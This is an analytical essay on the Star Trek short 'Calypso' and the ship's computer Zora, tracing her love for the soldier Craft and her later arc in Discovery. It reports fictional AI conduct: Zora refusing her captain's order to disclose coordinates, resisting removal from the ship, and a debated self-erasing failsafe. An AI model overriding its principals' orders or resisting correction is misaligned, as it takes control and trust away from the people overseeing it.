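# "Calypso" (Star Trek: Short Treks) and Zora, the ship's computer that learns to love

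## 2018: how "Calypso" was made and what happens in it

The American streaming service CBS All Access released "Calypso", a science-fiction film of about 17 minutes, on 8 November 2018 as part of *Star Trek: Short Treks*, a series of shorts. Its two characters are a wounded soldier who goes by the name of Craft, and Zora, the computer of the starship that picks him up. Zora has been alone for almost a thousand years and has become a person in that time. She nurses Craft, comes to love him, and lets him go home to his wife and son. Between 2020 and 2024, the full-length series *Star Trek: Discovery* took Zora up as a character and gave her a history. "Calypso" was her first appearance, but it is set later than the rest of her story.

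Star Trek television series and films have been made since 1966. Most follow the crew of a ship in Starfleet, the exploring and defence service of the United Federation of Planets, an alliance of worlds that includes Earth. *Discovery* (2017–2024) begins in the 2250s aboard the USS Discovery, and its first season concerns a war with the Klingons, old enemies of the Federation. Like nearly every Star Trek ship, the Discovery has a talking computer, which in the first season is just a piece of equipment.

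In July 2018 Alex Kurtzman, who had just taken sole charge of *Discovery*, announced four shorts for the months before the second season. He later said they were partly meant to give the writers more time to get that season right. CBS's *Star Trek: Short Treks To Premiere Oct. 4* (2018) set out the schedule, one short a month from 4 October to 3 January. Three follow characters already familiar to *Discovery* viewers: the young officer Tilly, the alien officer Saru and the swindler Harry Mudd. "Calypso", the second short, shares only the ship with the series.

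### The making of the short

Michael Chabon wrote the script for "Calypso" alone and shares the story credit with Sean Cochran. He had won a Pulitzer Prize for fiction but had never had a television script produced. The Los Angeles Times' *How novelist Michael Chabon lured Patrick Stewart back* (2020) called him a "TV newbie" and a lifelong fan. A babysitter had introduced him to the original series when he was ten. He got the job through Akiva Goldsman, an executive producer of *Discovery*, who was working on a film with him. Chabon was in the room while Goldsman discussed ideas for the shorts, and he said yes before Goldsman had finished asking, according to an interview with the Jewish News of Northern California quoted in ComicBook.com's *"Star Trek: Short Treks" Writer Teases "Calypso" Mystery*.

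Chabon settled on a wait of 1,000 years after trying a draft with a shorter, more reasonable gap and finding that the pathos disappeared. "If it's 1,000 years, you know the crew's not coming back," he told IndieWire, according to The A.V. Club's *Michael Chabon's far-future Star Trek short takes some intriguing cues from WALL-E*. He also built the story around *Funny Face*, the 1957 musical comedy with Fred Astaire and Audrey Hepburn. He argued that a future with our old films in its past is our own future, and one we could still reach. The title comes from Homer's *Odyssey*, in which the nymph Calypso keeps the shipwrecked Odysseus on her island for seven years.

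Olatunde Osunsanmi, who had directed an episode of *Discovery*'s first season, shot "Calypso" in Toronto in three days, as StarTrek.com's *Chabon Writes Short Trek, "Calypso"* reported from Chabon's Instagram post. He used *Discovery*'s standing sets, making it a bottle show, an episode that saves money by keeping a small cast on existing sets. TrekNews.net's *Short Treks: "Calypso"* noted that every scene takes place somewhere the audience had been before, but that the direction was economical enough that this hardly mattered. The episode depends heavily on how those rooms look when empty. To show the weeks Craft spends aboard, Osunsanmi put several Crafts in the mess hall at once, which Keith R.A. DeCandido praised in his review for Reactor. Small blue circles of light show where Zora is speaking from.

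Aldis Hodge, who plays Craft, also joined the project through Goldsman, for whom he had worked on the series *Underground*. Craft is the only flesh-and-blood character in the film. In StarTrek.com's *Hodge Goes It Alone in "Calypso"*, Hodge described the sets as "a city within a soundstage" and was surprised at how much of the ship was solid, with buttons that lit up when he pressed them. He acted alone on camera for most of the shoot, but an actress spoke Zora's lines on set so he had someone to answer.

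Two performers play Zora. Annabelle Wallis voices her, and Sash Striga dances in the scene near the end where Zora makes herself a body out of light. Memory Alpha, the fan-written Star Trek encyclopedia, lists Striga as "Zora Holo-Dancer". Wallis never shares the screen with Hodge. DeCandido thought Wallis kept the even tone one expects of a computer and let through just enough feeling to make a listener suspect there was more.

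### The plot

A man lies in an escape pod that has no engine. According to Doux Reviews' *Star Trek Short Treks*, he has been there for a month with nothing to watch but 1930s Betty Boop cartoons on a loop. He is unconscious and his life signs are failing when the USS Discovery catches the pod with a tractor beam, which Star Trek's ships use to tow things through space.

He wakes in the ship's sickbay in his underwear and bangs on the doors. The room provides a jumpsuit that is far too small. He then finds that his wounds have closed, though one old scar remains. A woman's voice explains that she left it in case it had sentimental value. She gives her name as Zora. He falsely gives his as Quarrel, and later tells her to call him Craft. Women at Warp's *Short Treks Recap* describes her manner from here on as flirting. She tailors a new jumpsuit to fit him, giggles, and leads him off to eat.

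In the mess hall, Craft still thinks a woman is hiding on board and invites her to join him. She laughs, and Basic Stuff Magazine quotes her reply as "Oh, dear, you thought I was alive?" She is the ship's computer, and she has been changing since the crew left almost a thousand years ago. She serves him tacos because it is Taco Tuesday and explains at some length what a taco is. Craft then asks what a Tuesday is.

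After eating and drinking, he begins to talk. He comes from Alcor IV, a planet that had no humans in the time of Discovery's crew but now has many. He has fought for ten years, without much conviction, in a war against a people called the V'draysh. He got away in one of their escape pods, which explains the cartoons, because he tells her the V'draysh are "in love with old things". He has a wife at home and a son whose childhood he has almost entirely missed.

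On the bridge, Craft works out how he might get back to them. Discovery could make the journey easily, but Zora refuses because her captain's last command was to hold position until the crew returned, and she cannot disobey it. Craft objects that the order came from someone "who's been dead for a thousand years", but she still refuses. The only other way off the ship is a single shuttle capable of warp (faster-than-light) travel. It was delivered just as the crew departed, so nobody has ever flown it or named it, and it has sat in its bay for the whole millennium. According to ScienceFiction.com's *Final Frontier Friday*, Alcor IV would be at the very edge of the shuttle's range even if the shuttle were new.

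So he stays, slings a hammock and watches recordings of his wife and son. Zora introduces him to waffles, plays chess with him and puts him in a sombrero for the next Taco Tuesday. One evening she makes popcorn and shows him *Funny Face*, her favourite film, as a life-size projection on the bridge. Her favourite part is Astaire and Hepburn's dance at the end.

Despite all this, he still looks out at the stars. Zora asks what he would be doing at home, and he describes a day fishing in a boat. She re-creates it with the ship's loudspeakers and air controls. She does it well, and it makes him sadder. But it also makes him see how much she has been doing for him, and he asks whether anybody has ever done something nice for her. She says it "never really came up".

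In response, he secretly learns Astaire's steps. He has the ship make him a coat like the one in the film, starts the scene on the bridge, and persuades Zora to be his leading lady instead of Audrey Hepburn. She gives herself a holographic body and they dance. At the end he almost kisses her, but then he remembers his wife, breaks off and starts to leave.

Zora tries to talk Craft out of his guilt, arguing that he has not betrayed anyone, because she is not a real person and what happened means nothing. He replies, "Liar," and a tear runs down the hologram's face.

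Later, she calls him to sickbay. She has made him a flight suit, and she tells him that he has kept his family waiting long enough. He will take the shuttle. Craft starts to thank her for saving his life and reminding him what it means to be human, but she interrupts: "Please, Craft. No poignant ironies." She then asks whether he would tell her his true name if they were lovers on his world. On Alcor IV, he answers, "you would give me my true name." Zora replies that she already has.

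She does not say what the name is. The audience finds out when Craft leaves the bay in the shuttle, which now has *Funny Face* written on its side. The crew had never named it, and Craft has only just been told that he may have it, so Zora must have named it before their conversation in sickbay. Women at Warp takes this as the answer to her riddle and concludes that Funny Face is what she calls Craft. Nobody in the film says so, but the reading closely fits the dialogue and the pun in his name, since a craft is also a vessel. On this reading, her last line only seems evasive, and she is telling Craft that she loves him, by the custom he has just described.

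Viewers' accounts differ on the closing image. DeCandido remembered the shuttle flying out with its new name. Doux Reviews describes Zora's hologram dancing with a hologram of Craft as the shuttle goes to warp.

### What Chabon left open

Chabon had said before the release that some of the mysteries would remain unsolved, and they did. The largest is what happened to the crew. TV Obsessive noted that viewers could not know why the crew left, where they went, who ordered them to go, or why they never came back. The film does not name the captain who ordered the ship to hold position. The reviewer thought the love story was partly a distraction from these questions and expected the second season to answer them. That was a reasonable guess, because Kurtzman had promised that the shorts would contain clues to what was coming. *Discovery* did not explain the ship's wait until its last episode,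 in 2024.

Women at Warp asked why Craft does not leave as soon as he learns of the shuttle. It is still old and untested when he finally boards it, and Alcor IV is no nearer. By then, however, he has danced with Zora, and she has told him to go.

Chabon gave a hint about only one of the mysteries, the V'draysh. In November 2018 he posted a photograph of Craft's sombrero on Instagram, and Will Perkins, the editor of the website That Shelf, asked underneath whether "V'draysh" was a syncope of "Federation" (a form of the word with sounds dropped from the middle). Chabon gave a playful yes, answering with a picture of a trophy and the words "Bonus points for syncope", as Ryan Britt recounted in Reactor's *Star Trek: Discovery Season 3 Easter Egg* (2019). The series confirmed it in 2020. In the second episode of *Discovery*'s third season, set in the far future, a gangster calls Saru a "V'draysh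 captain" and explains that the word is pidgin, a detail noted in Inverse's *Discovery Easter egg foreshadows a massive Federation twist*.

If the Federation became Craft's enemies, then their ancestors built the ship that saves him. Neither he nor Zora mentions this, and Craft shows no sign of knowing it. Hodge did not know either. On the day of the release, he asked fans whom they thought the war was with and wondered whether it was the Klingons. Britt suggested that the Federation of the future might have turned evil. The name "V'draysh" is not enough evidence for that, because it does not show who started the war or why. Inverse also pointed out that the Federation was so broken at the start of the third season that the V'draysh might be only a faction of it.

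The episode does not show how Craft's journey ends. He says he does not know whether he will reach home in a shuttle that has never flown before, or what he will find there after ten years of war. Zora is still under orders to hold position, and she stays where her captain left her.

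## 2018: how the short pictures a machine that has come to feel

Chabon explained where Zora came from in an interview with the trade outlet Deadline, quoted in TrekToday's *Chabon*. In his view, Star Trek has told two competing kinds of story about computers. In one, the computer is a menace, like Nomad in the original series episode "The Changeling". *Malfunction and Transcendence* (Mckee, 2023) describes Nomad as a deep-space probe that had the same mission as the starship Enterprise, to seek out new life, but malfunctioned and now intends to wipe out the human race for being imperfect. Chabon saw Nomad as typical of the mad computers of the late 1960s and early 1970s, and he traced the type onward through *The Terminator*.

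The other kind of story became well established with Data, the android officer of *Star Trek: The Next Generation* (1987–1994), who wants to become more human. Stories about Data are about what a human being is, and how much of a person is feeling and how much is logic. Chabon placed "Calypso" in this second tradition.

The short opens with a wounded man shut in sickbay and a voice from nowhere, which still plays on the fear of the dangerous machine. The writer at Doux Reviews kept expecting Zora to refuse Craft in the words of HAL 9000, the computer that kills its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. She does refuse to fly him home, but nothing sinister comes of it. Gizmodo's *Short Treks Dives Far Into the Future of Star Trek* contrasted HAL's detached red lights with Zora's friendly blue circles.

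Chabon told Deadline that a computer with no crew to look after for a thousand years would have spent the time upgrading herself. This resembles Data's effort to become more human, but with far more time to work on it. Her purpose is to serve the crew, so when Craft arrives and becomes her only crew member, she goes "a little bananas" trying to please him. Chabon said she also has an "underlying longing to keep him".

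Only some of this is on screen. In the film, Zora has been changing since the crew left, has given herself a name and still obeys her captain. The upgrading is Chabon's explanation of how she changed, and it comes from the interview, as does the idea that she treats Craft as crew. The series later gave a competing explanation, the sphere data, which is an ancient lifeform's memory stored in the ship's computer. Viewers have to infer from her actions that she longs to keep him.

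### What Zora's behaviour is evidence of

Zora is above all funny. She giggles, teases Craft and, as Women at Warp recalls, calls him a liar. Teasing takes a good grasp of what the other person expects, so it is evidence of intelligence. It is weak evidence of feeling, because a computer built to keep a crew cheerful could joke without feeling anything. She also laughs at Craft for thinking she was alive, which is even evidence against her having feelings, if we take her at her word.

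Her love of *Funny Face* is better evidence, since she acquired it when there was nobody aboard to please. But the classicist Amy Norgard (2024), in *Artificial Life, Divinity, and Mythology in Star Trek*, argues that Zora, cut off from people, learns romance by imitating films and uses this one to make sense of what she feels for Craft. Even after he persuades her to stop looking like Audrey Hepburn, her hologram keeps Hepburn's wedding gown and veil. Data similarly studied romance and acted the part of a boyfriend, until his partner realised there was no emotion behind it.

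Zora could be doing the same, but copying the film doesn't prove it. Craft also learns his half of the dance from the film, step by step, and no one concludes that he doesn't mean it. Many people learn romantic gestures from movies.

Chabon said that Zora had been lonely, and Gizmodo's reviewer saw both boredom and loneliness in her, but the film mostly shows her delight at having company. A machine whose purpose is to look after people would rush to help its first visitor in a thousand years, whether or not the wait had hurt. Seeing some of those years would help, but the story starts with Craft's pod. Her remark that anyone doing anything nice for her had "never really come up" shows that she went without kindness, but not that she minded.

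After the dance, Zora insists that she is not a real person and that none of it meant anything. Her denial is poor evidence because Craft feels guilty and she wants to comfort him. The tear on the hologram's face is harder to judge. People trust tears because they are difficult to fake, but the computer draws the hologram's whole face and can presumably draw a tear as easily as a veil. Still, the tear undermines her attempt to convince Craft that nothing happened. Either she does not fully control the image or part of her wants him to see that she doesn't mean what she says. A suspicious viewer could call the tear a trick to make him stay, though she soon sends him home.

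Craft has no doubts. His "Liar" goes further than a Starfleet judge did in "The Measure of a Man", an episode of *The Next Generation* that Norgard discusses. The judge ruled that Data was not Starfleet's property but left the question of his sentience to "saints and philosophers". Craft is hardly neutral, though, since he has just come close to kissing her.

When Zora lets Craft go, she loses the only company she has had in a millennium, and Norgard reads this as compassion. It could also be good service, since Craft needs to get home and Zora exists to meet her crew's needs. But he already needed to get home on his first day aboard. If duty were her only motive, she might have started preparing the shuttle then, unless she thought the flight too dangerous. At the farewell she cuts off his thanks with "This is hard enough already", according to the dialogue in Memory Alpha's *Calypso (episode)*.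 This line is the best evidence of feeling in the film, because he is already leaving and she gains nothing by pretending. A computer without feelings might still say it, but it is hard to see what purpose that would serve.

### Homer's nymph, and what Chabon changed

Craft's history is close to that of Odysseus, with ten years of war, a wife at home and a son growing up without him. Josh Edelglass, who loved the film, thought that its only link to Homer was the title (*Josh Reviews the Star Trek Short Film "Calypso," Written by Michael Chabon!*). Edelglass and Doux Reviews both describe the nymph Calypso as cursed to fall in love with one castaway after another. In Edelglass's version, a new man washes up every thousand years. Such a curse would suit Zora very well, but there is none in book 5 of the *Odyssey*, where Homer tells the story of Calypso and Odysseus's parting.

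In Samuel Butler's 1900 prose translation of Homer's *Odyssey*, Calypso finds Odysseus alone, astride the keel of his wrecked ship. She takes him in, grows fond of him and sets her heart on making him immortal and free from old age. In the short, Zora rescues Craft in much the same way, but although she heals his wounds, she leaves his old scar alone.

By the time Homer introduces the couple, Odysseus spends his days weeping on the shore. At night he sleeps with Calypso because she wants it and he has no choice. In the Greek, she "no longer" pleased him. The classicist Thomas Van Nortwick, writing for Dickinson College Commentaries, points out that this hints at an earlier, happier time, and he calls Calypso a "loving captor". Craft also longs for home, but the romance is largely his doing, since the dance is his present to Zora. Odysseus makes no such gesture to Calypso in book 5.

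The biggest change is in how the man gets away. In Homer, the goddess Athena pleads for Odysseus, and Zeus sends Hermes to tell Calypso to release him. Calypso is furious and says the gods are always jealous when a goddess takes a mortal man. But she cannot defy Zeus, so she goes down to the beach and tells Odysseus, without mentioning Hermes, that she is sending him away "of my own free will". No messenger comes to Zora, who, as Norgard notes, really does release Craft freely.

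In Van Nortwick's more sympathetic reading, Zeus decides that Odysseus will leave, but Calypso chooses to be generous rather than take out her anger on him. She gives him an axe, tools, cloth for sails, food, wine and a fair wind. Zora's gifts of a flight suit and shuttle closely match these. Chabon also kept a command that nobody can disobey, but the captain's order only requires the ship to hold position, so Zora is free to decide whether to let Craft go.

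Odysseus refuses to board a raft until Calypso swears by the river Styx that she means him no harm, but Craft asks for no such promise before he boards a shuttle that has never flown. Viewers who take the parallel seriously have reason to worry about Craft, because the sea god Poseidon wrecks the raft, and the clothes Calypso gave Odysseus nearly drown him.

### *Brief Encounter* and Pygmalion

In Britt's *Michael Chabon Says Parents Must Believe in a Sci-Fi Future*, an interview for the parenting site Fatherly, Chabon likened the love story to *Brief Encounter*, the 1945 film in which two people married to others meet at a railway station, fall in love and part. "It's not a Pygmalion story," he said.

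In the Roman poet Ovid's telling, the sculptor Pygmalion carves his ideal woman and falls in love with the statue, which a goddess then brings to life. Stories about men and artificial women often follow this pattern. "Calypso" doesn't, because Craft did not make Zora and nobody made her for him. She had her name and her favourite film before he arrived. Norgard adds that Pygmalion's statue never gets a name, and that Zora, the artificial figure in this story, brings herself to life.

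"Calypso" still has some of the Pygmalion myth in it. Norgard calls *Funny Face* a retelling of the myth, since Fred Astaire's character has a young woman made over into a fashion model and they fall in love. She also points out that Zora gives herself a body only at a man's urging, which lessens her independence. But Zora does most of the making over in the short. She dresses and feeds Craft, teaches him about tacos and, if the name on the shuttle is meant for him, names him.

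The comparison with *Brief Encounter* explains the tone of the ending and why Craft's marriage matters so much, but it fits Zora less well. Both lovers in that film have homes to go back to, and either can leave. Zora has only an empty ship, and for most of the story she decides whether Craft can leave it.

### Love or captivity

Britt described Craft as "ensnared" by Zora and compared the short to *Her*, the 2013 film about a man who falls in love with his computer's operating system, but without the consent. Although he was at least partly joking, the lack of consent is the most serious objection to the romance. Craft may fall in love with Zora, but he isn't well placed to refuse her. She runs the doors, the air and the food, and he has learned nearly everything he knows about his position from her. Chabon has also said that she longs to keep him.

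The order to hold position is almost certainly real rather than an excuse, because Zora had been obeying it for centuries before there was anyone to deceive. In his review for Reactor, DeCandido took her at her word that she is still a computer and can't move until somebody gives her new orders. Neither the film nor Chabon's account explains why a mind that has spent a thousand years improving itself never got free of that one instruction. She may be unable to, or she may never have wanted to, since giving it up would mean admitting that the crew is dead.

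The shuttle is the harder case. Zora tells Craft about it and its problems early on, though keeping quiet would have been the simplest way to trap him. According to Women at Warp, she points out, correctly, that the shuttle is old and untested. In Memory Alpha's stronger summary, she tells him he cannot go home because the shuttle probably won't work after a millennium. If that is what she means, she has changed her mind by the end, and the film does not show her repairing or testing anything in between.

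That is not enough to make her a liar, because the danger is real, and Craft still mentions it when he says goodbye. But Zora tells him the risks without helping him reduce them. She controls the ship and has plenty of time, yet as far as the film shows, she makes him waffles and never offers to check the shuttle. When she finally sends him off, she tells him that he has kept his family waiting long enough, as if he alone had caused the delay.

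So the charge of captivity fails in its strong form, because Zora does not hide the way out and hands it over without being told to when Craft needs it. A weaker version holds, because for some weeks she let a discouraging fact keep him there, and this suited her. That is a very human failing. It is also the best sign on screen of the longing that Chabon described, since a computer with no wishes of its own would have had no reason to put off the shuttle except the danger.

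### The reviews

Most reviewers did not pursue the point. Gizmodo found Zora charming and much kinder than Homer's nymph, and thought she and Craft were both better for having met. DeCandido called the story sweet and tragic and placed it in a long Star Trek tradition of treating artificial intelligence as no less real for being artificial. His main complaint was that Taco Tuesday had survived into the 23rd century. Paul Simpson gave the film 10 out of 10 at Sci-Fi Bulletin and thought its question of whether a computer can love or grieve was central to Star Trek.

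The reviewer for Women at Warp, a feminist Star Trek site, was less convinced. She admired the acting, but as soon as she heard Zora's sultry voice she could predict the story, in which an artificial intelligence with a sexy voice falls in love. She added that Star Trek had already done romance with a hologram. She could not see how Zora had reminded Craft what it means to be human, or when he had forgotten. She also thought the film glossed over some horrible implications, including the possibility that Zora might float there watching *Funny Face* until her power ran out.

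Norgard's article adds some weight to the complaint about the voice. Star Trek's computers have nearly always had women's voices, and the voice comes with the job of looking after the crew. Zora breaks with this by wanting something for herself. But she also cooks, sews and soothes, and Norgard argues that this motherly side keeps her from seeming a threat.

DeCandido's review best answers the charge of predictability. He had worried that "Calypso" would repeat the short before it, another two-person story that begins with a stranger coming aboard, but he concluded that the execution matters more than the idea. The plot addresses Craft's lost humanity. He arrives after ten years of a war he hardly believed in and gives a false name to the first voice that is kind to him, but by the end he is learning a dance to please somebody else.

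The objection about Zora's future is much harder to answer. Doux Reviews argued that only memory is real to a computer, so Zora can keep Craft for as long as she remembers him, and that this is why her hologram dances with a hologram of him at the end. But before Craft came, Zora could project Astaire and Hepburn on the bridge for company whenever she liked, and according to Chabon she was still lonely.

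## 2019 to 2022: the series gives Zora an origin, fears and a hearing

In Chabon's account, Zora became a person by spending a thousand years alone and upgrading herself. In *Discovery*, she became one much faster and with a crew around her. The second season (2019) put an alien's memories into the ship's computer. By the end of 2021, the computer had a name, a sense of humour and an offer to join Starfleet.

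### The sphere data

The alien is a giant living sphere that has travelled through space and gathered records for some 100,000 years. It traps Discovery and sends a virus into the ship's systems. In IMDb's synopsis, Michael Burnham, the heroine of the series, suspects that it is trying to communicate. Saru works out that the sphere is dying and wants its knowledge to survive, and he persuades the captain to lower the shields. The sphere transmits its data, lets the ship go and dies.

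Control, a hostile artificial intelligence trying to end all sentient life, wants the sphere data, and the crew can't remove it from the ship's computer. So they take the ship 930 years into the future, where Control can't follow.

The crew have now lost everyone they knew. In "Forget Me Not", from November 2020, the ship's doctor, Hugh Culber, finds their stress levels alarming, and Saru asks the computer for advice. An image of the sphere flashes across a display and the computer's manner changes completely, according to Stobie's *RECAP* for StarTrek.com. Den of Geek noted that the voice also changes, from Julianne Grossman, the computer's usual performer, to Annabelle Wallis. The computer suggests a shared meal and talks about Charlie Chaplin and Buster Keaton. The crew quarrel at the dinner but later apologize, and the whole ship watches a Keaton film. Saru tells Culber that the sphere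 data may now want to protect them.

A film recommendation is weak evidence for this change. *You're a responsibility hoarder* (2020), a review on Tor.com, left open whether the change was good or bad, because Star Trek has often made artificial intelligence the villain.

In "There Is a Tide...", released that December, a crime syndicate that has seized the ship tries to delete the sphere data. According to Memory Beta, a fan-written encyclopedia, the data escapes into some of the ship's repair robots. Tilly, who is leading an attempt to retake the ship, runs into three of them. They project a Keaton clip, which Redshirts Always Die's *Rediscovering Star Trek Discovery* (2021) explains as the sign that the sphere data is inside. Stobie's *Recap* describes them promising, in Wallis's voice, to help Tilly.

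The hijackers threatened the data as much as the crew, so self-preservation would explain the alliance equally well. Jammer's Reviews complained that the series used the sphere data to advance the plot but had never told a proper story about it, which it later did in the fourth season.

By then the crew call the computer Zora. She first says that she has feelings near the end of "The Examples", in December 2021. Burnham, now the captain, has just let a prisoner stay behind on a doomed asteroid because he wanted to die there as penance for a killing. In the captions to the University of Auckland's *The Examples* (2022), Zora hears sorrow in the captain's voice, offers her condolences and says that weighing duty against compassion can be painful. Burnham asks whether she feels emotions. "It is a recent development," Zora says. Zora could detect sorrow just by analysing Burnham's voice, so Burnham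 has only Zora's word that she feels emotions herself.

### "Stormy Weather"

The season's threat is the dark matter anomaly, or DMA, a moving region of destruction that has wrecked the home planet of Burnham's partner, Book. Somebody built it, but nobody knows who. In the next episode, Discovery enters a rift that the DMA has torn in space to look for clues, and the ship's outside sensors go blank. A robot flies out to investigate and disintegrates, with a noise like screaming over the speakers. Whatever destroyed it will reach the ship in about 33 minutes.

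Gray Tal, who isn't a member of the crew, is stuck in the lounge during all this. He had died, and his partner Adira and Dr Culber helped move his mind into a synthetic body, which he is still getting used to. In the captions to University of Auckland's *Stormy Weather* (2022), he asks Zora whether losing her outside senses has left her numb. It has done nearly the reverse. She can still sense the inside of the ship, but she can't tell what matters. She is acutely aware of a 0.08% variance in the shuttle bay's climate control and a slight rise in the power going to one lieutenant's heat lamp. Gray compares it to consciously noticing every breath and heartbeat. Resetting her routing system hasn't helped, and two rounds of thorough diagnostics before the mission found nothing wrong with her.

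So Gray proposes a game from the Trill, a people some of whom carry inside them a second creature with the memories of its earlier hosts. Trill Guardians teach the game to new hosts whose senses are confused, and Gray has been playing it to settle into his new body. After a few turns, 83% of Zora's low-priority processes have returned to the background.

With her attention restored, Zora notices something odd on the hull at Deck 17. Gray tells her to inform the captain. She objects that she can't identify the cause, and he has to tell her again. She warns the captain, and soon afterwards the hull gives way. A doctor gets most people out of the corridor, but Ensign Cortez stays to finish a repair. Zora counts down and closes an emergency containment field to save the rest of the ship. Cortez is still on the breached side and dies.

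Gray realises that if Zora felt the damage on the hull, some outside signals must be reaching her, and she might be able to follow one out of the rift. Zora says she can't. In private she tells Burnham that she is afraid of what is out there, blames herself for Cortez's death, and fears the captain no longer trusts her. Burnham says that doesn't matter right now.

Burnham then tells Zora that at the age of ten she hid in a cabinet, listening while attackers came for her parents, and that she blamed herself for years. Zora objects that Burnham was a child, whereas she herself is "a sentient organism living inside of a supercomputer" that can run countless scenarios. Burnham answers that Zora is talking about logic, while she is talking about feelings. The answer is kind but avoids the point, because Zora did hesitate over a warning that only she could give. The episode never settles whether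 an earlier warning would have saved Cortez.

Zora agrees to try. The crew find that the DMA has carried particles in from the edge of the galaxy, so the particles should be thickest where it broke through. They resonate at 218 kilohertz, which lets Zora send out a pulse and steer by the echo, as a submarine does with sonar. The shields will fail on the way and the ship will overheat, so everyone except Burnham goes into the transporter's pattern buffer, which normally stores a person for the few seconds it takes to beam them somewhere. Burnham stays on the bridge in a protective suit.

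Partway out, Zora loses the signal among 287 pressure leaks and a failing food machine on Deck Five. She has been trying to play Gray's game by herself, but it has stopped working. Burnham admits that she is afraid too and tells Zora that what helped was Zora's control over her own processes, not the game. They keep talking, and when part of the hull tears away, Zora says of the failing systems, "I feel them dying."

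As the heat overcomes her, Burnham makes Zora responsible for bringing the crew back, and this time she says she trusts her. Burnham then asks for a distraction, and Zora sings "Stormy Weather", an old song about a woman whose man has gone. Burnham wakes in sickbay with everyone safe.

DeCandido, reviewing the episode for Reactor, loved the song. He also saw the plot as a new version of an old Star Trek story in which an artificial being acquires emotions and goes wrong. Rayna, in the original series, and Lal, the android daughter Data builds in *The Next Generation*, both die from their emotions, while Zora lives with hers.

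This is better evidence of feeling than most of what "Calypso" offers, where nearly everything Zora does for Craft could also pass for good service. Here her fear makes her worse at her job when the crew most need her, and she gains nothing by it. A computer that only imitated emotion to please people would hardly tell them it was too frightened to steer. It also matters that company helped her when a reset had not, though a sceptic could reply that the game merely gave a confused machine one thing to concentrate on. Still, something in her scatters her attention, stops her acting and eases when a friend talks to her, much as fear does in people, whether or not it feels like anything to her.

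### The refusal and the failsafe

In the next episode, "...But to Connect", Zora's concern for the crew puts her in conflict with them. She has calculated where the DMA's makers live, somewhere beyond the edge of the galaxy, but she won't tell anyone. She explains that if the crew knew, they would go there and be in great danger. When Burnham orders her to reveal the location, Zora replies, "I'm sorry, Captain. I will not" (University of Auckland, *But to Connect*, 2022). She can disobey her captain at this point, although the Zora of "Calypso" says that she cannot.

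Starfleet sends Dr Kovich, a specialist in artificial sentience, to evaluate her. Its regulations forbid fully sentient artificial intelligence in a ship's systems. If he decides that Zora is a risk, he can extract her consciousness and put it in another form, which she may choose. Nobody could remove the sphere data in the 2250s, but technology has improved. Zora doesn't want to leave. She says that the ship is her body and that she is as attached to it as the others are to theirs.

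Paul Stamets, the scientist who runs the ship's experimental drive, is terrified of Zora because she is sentient, controls every system on board, and has emotions that have begun to override her normal functions. The only other sentient AI he has met is Control. Culber, his partner, points out that Control had no emotions. Stamets thinks Zora's emotions make her worse, because she might open an airlock in anger or fire torpedoes in a panic. Saru insists that she has only ever shown good intentions, but Kovich has already pointed out that everyone believes their own intentions are good.

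Stamets has a strong case, because fear had left Zora unable to do her job only one episode earlier. Den of Geek's reviewer was relieved that somebody was finally raising these arguments.

Zora tries to reassure Stamets by building a failsafe that would immediately erase her sentience if she behaved threateningly. Stamets likes it, but Gray and Adira argue that nobody should hold a sentient being's life in their hands for their own benefit. Gray is himself a mind in an artificial body. Adira is the first human to join successfully with a Trill symbiont, and some of the Trill wanted to kill them for it. Stamets calls the device a safety switch that they may never need. When a colleague points out that anyone aboard could destroy the ship, he replies that he knows his colleagues' values and that Starfleet can discipline them. But the failsafe would kill Zora, and Starfleet doesn't keep order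 among the rest of the crew with devices that could kill them.

Kovich also notices that Zora is willing to destroy herself, which a ship's computer shouldn't be, so he asks for her primary function. "To care for the crew of Discovery," she says. A ship's computer isn't programmed with that purpose, and when he asks who gave it to her, she answers, "I did." Her choice explains both the failsafe and the refusal, since in each case she puts the crew's safety first. But it doesn't make her safe to live in, because she has already decided once that caring for people means overruling them.

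### The dreams

The crew then examine her systems. Everything seems normal except for a tiny area whose code matches no known syntax. Adira had seen it before and taken it for a leftover from a 930-year-old system. Zora says it appeared by itself, without her intending it, and gives them full access. They find images of the sphere, the ship's arrival in the future, and affectionate moments among the crew. They conclude that the area is her subconscious and that the images may be dreams, which other AIs have only if someone has programmed them to. They think she may be using the dreams to sort the sphere's memories and her own through her new emotions.

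Stamets asks whether Zora could have chosen images she thinks they want to see. The others answer that she seems not to have known about the area, and that deliberate tampering would have left other signs. The first answer relies on Zora's own account, and nobody explains what the signs would be. Even if the dreams are genuine, they are only partly reassuring. They suggest that she loves the crew, which Stamets never really denied, but they also mean that part of her mind works without her knowledge, which makes her promises about how she will behave a little less reliable.

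A conversation with Zora changes his mind. He tells her that he wants to trust her as he trusts the others, and that trust has to go both ways, so she must trust the crew with the coordinates. She asks for a moment, reviews their record and finds that they consistently act with care for others, which she hadn't considered. She is still somewhat afraid, but she gives them the coordinates. DeCandido, in Reactor's *We cannot let fear define us* (2021), especially liked that she reaches this decision by rationally analyzing her own emotional response. Her decision is also the best answer to Stamets in the episode, because she has let evidence correct an earlier decision that she made out of fear.

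### The ruling

Kovich finds that Zora is a new life-form. Zora says that being seen "feels marvellous." Saru concludes that the rule against integrated AI no longer applies, and Kovich agrees.

Zora is undoubtedly sentient and part of the ship, so she can escape the ban only if she isn't artificial. That argument has some merit. Britt, in *Star Trek canon just radically changed one huge starship AI rule*, stressed that nobody constructed her. Her mind arose from the sphere's memories and the ship's systems and history, and she describes herself as more than the sum of those parts.

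But the reason for the ban has little to do with how Zora came about. Britt inferred that the ban stems from the M-5, a computer in the original series that takes over the Enterprise and kills people, though the new episode doesn't name it. In his account, the M-5 went wrong because its inventor had fed human brain patterns into it and made it too human. If that is the danger, Zora's fears and attachments make her a clear case of it, whatever anyone calls her.

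The Spool's *This week's Star Trek* said that the finding "seems like a cheat". The ruling does not change the practical objections to a ship that has moods and can refuse orders. The reviewer also found the last twist too neat. Stamets asks whether Kovich would really have extracted Zora, and Kovich says that he was evaluating the crew as well. If Stamets had not changed his mind, Kovich would have recommended moving him to another ship. The twist does take much of the danger out of the hearing in retrospect.

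After the ruling, Stamets's one remaining worry is that Zora could still put her feelings above the captain's orders, since she is the only one aboard outside the chain of command. Zora says she would very much like to join it, and he proposes that she enter Starfleet as a specialist. She would swear an oath, subject to her superiors' approval, and live under the same rules as the others. The failsafe can then be removed, though Zora has built it so that she can't dismantle it herself.

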